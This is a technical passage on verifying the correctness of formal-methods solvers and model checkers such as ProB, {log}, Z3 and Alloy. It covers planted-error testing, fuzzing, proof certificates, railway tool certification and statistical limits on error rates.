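Bad input can also make a correct procedure give misleading answers. In *Combining Type Checking and Set Constraint Solving to Improve Automated Software Verification*, Cristiá and Rossi (2022) describe a variable X that holds the colour of a traffic light. If a programming error sets X to 2, the condition that X is red, yellow or green is false. {log} gives the same answer when X is green and the condition allows only red or yellow. When the user tries to prove a property by refuting its negation, either answer looks like a proof. {log}'s type checker reports the value 2 as an error if the user has turned the checker on.

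The definitions a tool implements may also contain mistakes. ProB's developers took theirs from Abrial's book on B and found several errors in it. In a law about composition, the book has ran(p) where it should have ran(q). In the staff records, with dept as p and manager as q, following dept and then manager leads to {Ben, Dora}, the range of manager, while the range of dept is {Sales, Repairs}.

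### Benchmarks and planted errors

Most solver benchmarks measure speed. If every formula in a benchmark is a true property, a solver that always answered "proved" would get a perfect score. {log}'s array benchmark has this weakness.

ProB's developers run benchmarks every day, and several times an unexpected change in speed has led them to a bug. For example, a faulty version may go through every possible value when it should stop at the first solution.

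They also have three large sets of correctness tests:

- more than 1,000 handwritten unit tests of single operations, such as {1} ∪ {2} = {1, 2}
- more than 1,100 regression tests, which replay saved runs of B models
- more than 500 mathematical laws, such as dom(f ∪ g) = dom(f) ∪ dom(g), for which ProB searches for a counterexample

To compare them, Bendisposto and colleagues planted four errors in ProB. "Caught" means that at least one test failed:

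| Planted error | Unit tests | Regression tests | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set difference in place of intersection | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A subtle mistake in multiplication | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Swapped arguments in the test for "not a function" | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Skipping some values during a search | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The regression tests missed all four errors, although they replay whole models. The laws did best, but they missed the error that matters most to anyone who relies on a result of "no counterexample found". ProB tests a law by searching for values that break it, so a version that skips values can also skip the ones that would expose the error. Four errors are too few to estimate how many real errors these tests catch.

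ProB also checks itself while it runs by evaluating each property twice, once trying to show that it is true and once trying to show that it is false. If both attempts succeed, ProB has a bug. If both fail, either the property is undefined, as with x = 2/y when y is 0, or ProB has a bug. With an error planted in the membership test, ProB reported that iv ∉ {bb} was both true and false. The method can't detect a wrong sum, because both evaluations use the same implementation of addition.

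### Random testing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. It is hard to apply to solvers because the right answer to a random formula is usually unknown. One method is differential testing, which gives the same formula to two solvers. If one returns "sat" and the other "unsat", one of them is wrong.

Such campaigns keep finding bugs in the two best-known SMT solvers, Z3 and cvc5. *Once4All* (2025) reports 45, of which the developers confirmed 43. Most were crashes, which interrupt work but don't produce wrong answers, and four were soundness bugs. Three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years. In a later six-month campaign, *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reported 20 bugs in each solver, all but one of them new. One bug made Z3 return "satisfiable" for a formula combining integers with a cosine and print values that did not satisfy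 it.

B and TLA+ tools have had less attention of this kind. When Bendisposto and colleagues translated ProB's laws into TLA+, they found various bugs in TLC.

Bug counts are a poor way to rank solvers. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the number of bugs found depends as much on how reliable the program is and how much it has already been fuzzed as on how good the method is. The bugs found in Z3 and cvc5 therefore don't show that {log} is safer. None of these campaigns tested {log}, so their results can't be used to estimate how many bugs the same effort would find in it.

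### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

Some solvers can justify an "unsatisfiable" answer with a certificate, a proof whose steps are simple enough for a small independent program to check. The user then doesn't have to trust the solver, since a wrong answer would need an invalid proof, which the checker should reject.

The corrected access rule from the Alloy section gives a short example. Here r₁ and r₂ mean that the user belongs to group 1 or 2, directly or through nesting, and d₁ and d₂ mean that the file denies the group. A counterexample would have to satisfy six clauses, which are conditions joined only by "or":

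```
1.  r₁ ∨ r₂        3.  d₁ ∨ r₂        5.  ¬r₁ ∨ ¬d₁
2.  r₁ ∨ d₂        4.  d₁ ∨ d₂        6.  ¬r₂ ∨ ¬d₂
```

The first four state that the denied list covers the user, and the last two that canRead sees no denied group. In LRAT, a common certificate format, each step adds a clause and lists the earlier clauses that justify it:

```
7.  r₁               because of 1, 2, 6
8.  contradiction    because of 7, 5, 3, 4, 6
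```

To check step 7, the checker assumes that r₁ is false. Clause 1 then makes r₂ true, clause 2 makes d₂ true, and clause 6 fails, so r₁ must be true. In step 8, r₁ is true by step 7, so clause 5 makes d₁ false. Clauses 3 and 4 then make r₂ and d₂ true, and clause 6 fails again. The checker does not need to search, because the certificate lists the clauses in the right order.

This certificate proves that the six clauses contradict each other, but not that they describe the Alloy model. Suppose a bug made Kodkod's translation ignore the `within` relation. Belonging to a group would then mean direct membership only, and the original, faulty `canRead` would produce the same six clauses. The certificate would be valid and the checker would accept it, but Ana could still read the payroll file.

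Sundance makes a mistake of this kind. It treats every assumption in its input as permanent, even those that hold for only part of a file. In one test, the only contradiction involved an assumption that had been withdrawn earlier in the file. Sundance answered "unsat" and produced a valid proof, which Philipp's checker accepted, but the proof was for a problem that still included the withdrawn assumption.

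Proof checkers can be wrong too. Philipp found that three widely used checkers accept "proofs" that satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable. One of them, drat-trim, parses −010 as −8 because it treats numbers with a leading zero as octal.

Philipp proposes proving the checkers correct. For most certificate formats, AI agents wrote two checkers, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. Verus relies on Z3, so Philipp extended Z3 to produce certificates. The new checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 formulas that arose in verifying 20 Rust packages, including the checkers themselves. This took about as long as the verification.

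The trusted parts still include the compilers, the parsers, most of Verus's translation from Rust and the checkers' specifications. The format covers what those packages needed but excludes finite sets, so it can't yet certify Z3's answers about sets, such as the faulty one above.

### Certifying the translation

Grounding replaces statements about "all" or "some" objects with statements about each object by name. Kodkod does something similar when it turns relations into Boolean variables. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates to grounding.

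Suppose every department with staff must have a manager or be exempt. The staffed departments are Sales and Repairs, only Repairs is exempt, and the solver has to decide which departments get a manager. The grounder logs the following steps:

1. Replace "every department with staff" with the two names. This gives (Managed(Sales) ∨ Exempt(Sales)) ∧ (Managed(Repairs) ∨ Exempt(Repairs)).
2. Split the result into two formulas.
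3. Replace Exempt(Sales) with "false" and Exempt(Repairs) with "true", since both are known.
4. Simplify the first formula to Managed(Sales), and delete the second because it is true.

The checker repeats each step on the original specification and compares the result with the formula that the solver receives. If the grounder had lost Sales in the first step, the two would differ and the checker would reject the translation. Together, this check and a SAT certificate verify the steps from the specification to the result "unsatisfiable".

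The grounder succeeded on 505 of 515 test problems. The checker ran out of memory on 66 of these and out of time on three, leaving 436. In most cases, checking made the process two to three times slower. Nobody has yet proved the checker correct, although it is small enough that a proof is feasible.

The method doesn't yet apply to Alloy because it has no rules for set sizes or transitive closure and requires the user to first rewrite the specification in a restricted form. No certificate covers that rewriting, which appears to change the meaning of one of the paper's examples. The original condition is that some node in a graph has an edge to every other node. A graph with a single node meets it, because there are no other nodes. The rewritten version includes a condition that starts "for every node x there is a different node y such that". If "there is" covers the rest of the formula, as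 it does elsewhere in the paper, no graph with a single node can meet this condition. The solver could then correctly report, with certificates for every step, that the rewritten problem has no solution, even though the original has one.

### Two tools on one problem

When a solver provides no certificate, a second tool can check its answer. For data validation at the train manufacturer Alstom, CLEARSY and ProB's developers ran a separately written Java program, PredicateB, on the same properties as ProB. The company Systerel used its own tool, Ovado, first and ProB as the check. PredicateB was often much slower than ProB, and engineers had to rewrite some properties for it. This rewriting is a weak point because the two tools' results may then match even though they checked different properties.

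Using two tools helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each misses one violation in 100, independently of the other, both miss one in 10,000. If half of each tool's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same misread rule, both miss at least one in 200.

ProB's developers tested its parser and printer by having ProB print a model, read the printed text and print it again, and then comparing the two versions. The test missed some mistakes because they had based both the parser and the printer on the English manual for Atelier B, which contained errors about operator precedence. They found the mistakes when they passed the printed models to Atelier B's own parser, and they counted 26 errors in the manual.

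*Portus* provides a second way to check Alloy models by replacing Kodkod's translation with one for SMT solvers. If the two methods gave different results, that would reveal a translation error like the invented one above. Comparing them would not reveal a wrong assertion, because both start from the same Alloy model.

Philipp raises the same concern about software written by AI. All the agents used models from one family, so two checkers written by separate agents may contain the same misunderstanding.

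### Testing the theory behind a model checker

Some model checkers save time by skipping redundant orders of events, a technique called partial-order reduction. Adding Alice and Bob to the birthday book in either order leads to the same state, so exploring one order seems enough.

Skipping an order of operations isn't always safe. Suppose the invariant is that Bob is in the book only if Alice is. A search that always adds Alice first visits the empty book, {Alice} and {Alice, Bob}, and finds no violation. It never reaches {Bob}, where the invariant fails. A theory of partial-order reduction must therefore state when skipping an order is safe, and a missing condition causes every tool that follows the theory to miss counterexamples.

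The ABZ 2026 programme includes a talk by Mara Miulescu and Thomas Neele on a method for testing such theories in Alloy. Alloy suits the task because a counterexample is a small state machine, with four states in the Alice and Bob example. A bounded search can refute a theory but can't prove it, and it doesn't test the code that implements the theory.

### What a railway tool certificate attests

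Railway standards require evidence that the tools behind safety-critical software are fit for their purpose. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical reference work, the 2011 edition of the standard EN 50128 introduced classes of tools with different requirements:

| Class | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output neither becomes part of the software nor serves to verify it | A text editor for notes |
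| T2 | It supports testing or verification, so a fault can hide a defect but can't put one into the software | ProB for data validation |
| T3 | Its output contributes to the software or its data | A compiler, or a translator from B0 to C |

The class depends on how the tool is used. ProB's developers also want to qualify it for T3, which they say would require a second tool chain. If ProB ran inside a vehicle as a safety shield, it would be part of the operating software and would have to meet the stricter requirements for such software.

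EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in November 2023 and keeps its three tool classes. NEK's *Railway Applications* (2023) is the Norwegian edition of the new standard. QA Systems' *From EN 50128 to EN 50716* quotes a clause that requires projects to justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools at all four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Lecomte and Germain add that the new standard highly recommends formal methods at every level, whereas the old one merely recommended them at SIL 1 and 2.

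The CLEARSY Data Solver combines ProB with a rule engine called Caval. In *The safety-critical data validation tool is certified T2 SIL4* (2021), CLEARSY announced the tool's first certificate under EN 50128, issued by the assessor CERTIFER. CLEARSY (2025) reported the certificate's renewal for a new version that runs calculations in parallel.

exida's certificate for another tool, *CodeSonar Static Analysis Tool* (2023), lists the clause of the standard that the assessors applied, the tool's function, its class and level, and restrictions on its use. The listed function is to detect and report various defects in C and C++ programs. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the tool finds every defect, although the tool has the same T2 class for SIL 4 as the Data Solver.

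A T2 certificate means that an independent assessor found that the tool met the standard's requirements for a stated use. It does not prove that the tool is free of bugs, measure its error rate, or show that a user's rules are correct. In CLEARSY's ValidAItion project, the programs that convert the simulator's data for the Data Solver have no certificate, so they could lose a balise before it reaches the certified part. The project used Caval 2.6.0-rc3, whose name suggests a release candidate. Anyone relying on a certificate should compare its version number with the installed one.

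### What 1,000 correct answers show

Suppose a tester gives a solver 1,000 formulas with known answers, and every verdict is right. If the solver gave wrong verdicts at a rate p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The tests are thus compatible with an error rate of up to about three wrong verdicts in 1,000. The 3/n rule used for the highway runs comes from this reasoning.

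An error rate of 0.3% is high for a large project. The landing gear model in {log} had 465 obligations, so at that rate the expected number of wrong verdicts would be 1.4, and the chance of at least one would be 75%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the error rate would have to be about 0.002%, and it would take roughly 140,000 tests without an error to support such a rate. Automatic testing can reach such numbers; for example, two of Philipp's checkers agreed on 196,215 cases for a single feature.

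The calculation assumes that the tests are independent random samples of the formulas the solver will meet in use. It can fail in several ways:

- **The tests may be too similar.** From one unit test for union, ProB's test generator derives 1,358 variants. They are useful for finding bugs, but they don't count as 1,358 independent samples.
- **They may contain few false properties.** A solver can wrongly "prove" only a property that is false. If 100 of the 1,000 tests are false properties, the limit for wrong proofs is about 3%.
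- **They may avoid the faulty operation.** With set difference in place of intersection, ProB still passed more than 1,100 regression tests. The formula would put the error rate below 0.3%, but set difference gives a wrong result for every intersection whose first set isn't empty.
- **The solver may change.** The limit applies to the version and settings that the tester used. If a test fails and the developers repair the solver, the count has to start again with new tests.

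The second problem is easy to overlook because most of a project's own proof obligations are true, so a solver's good record on them is weak evidence that it would detect a false one.

### Checks that a user can run

Users can't repeat the developers' tests, but they can test the solver on their own specification, where representative formulas are easy to find.

One way to check a solver is to plant a fault and run the same check again. The fault could be replacing ⊕ with ∪ in Transfer, deleting the precondition of addBirthday or changing a limit in the data. The solver should report a failure each time. If it doesn't, the invariant may be too weak, the scope too small or the solver wrong. Sullivan, who works on testing Alloy models, notes that the usual automatic changes don't resemble the mistakes people commonly make, so errors from the project's own history are better faults to plant.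 Planting at least one fault for each kind of operator also guards against the intersection problem.

Searching for a witness, a state in which the operation happens, guards against a vacuous proof and can also expose a solver bug. The user can add a known example to the formula by hand, such as a book that contains only Bob and a request to add Alice. If the solver finds no solution to the general formula but accepts the example, the two results contradict each other and the solver has a bug. Every counterexample is also worth checking by putting its values into the original formula, preferably in another tool.

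**A second solver** can check the first, and it should use a different translation and a different engine. The comparison should include the planted faults so that it covers false properties too. If the two solvers disagree, the user can delete parts of the formula as long as the disagreement remains. What is left is often short enough to settle by hand, as with the formula about B ∪ B, and it is also what the solver's developers need to find the fault.
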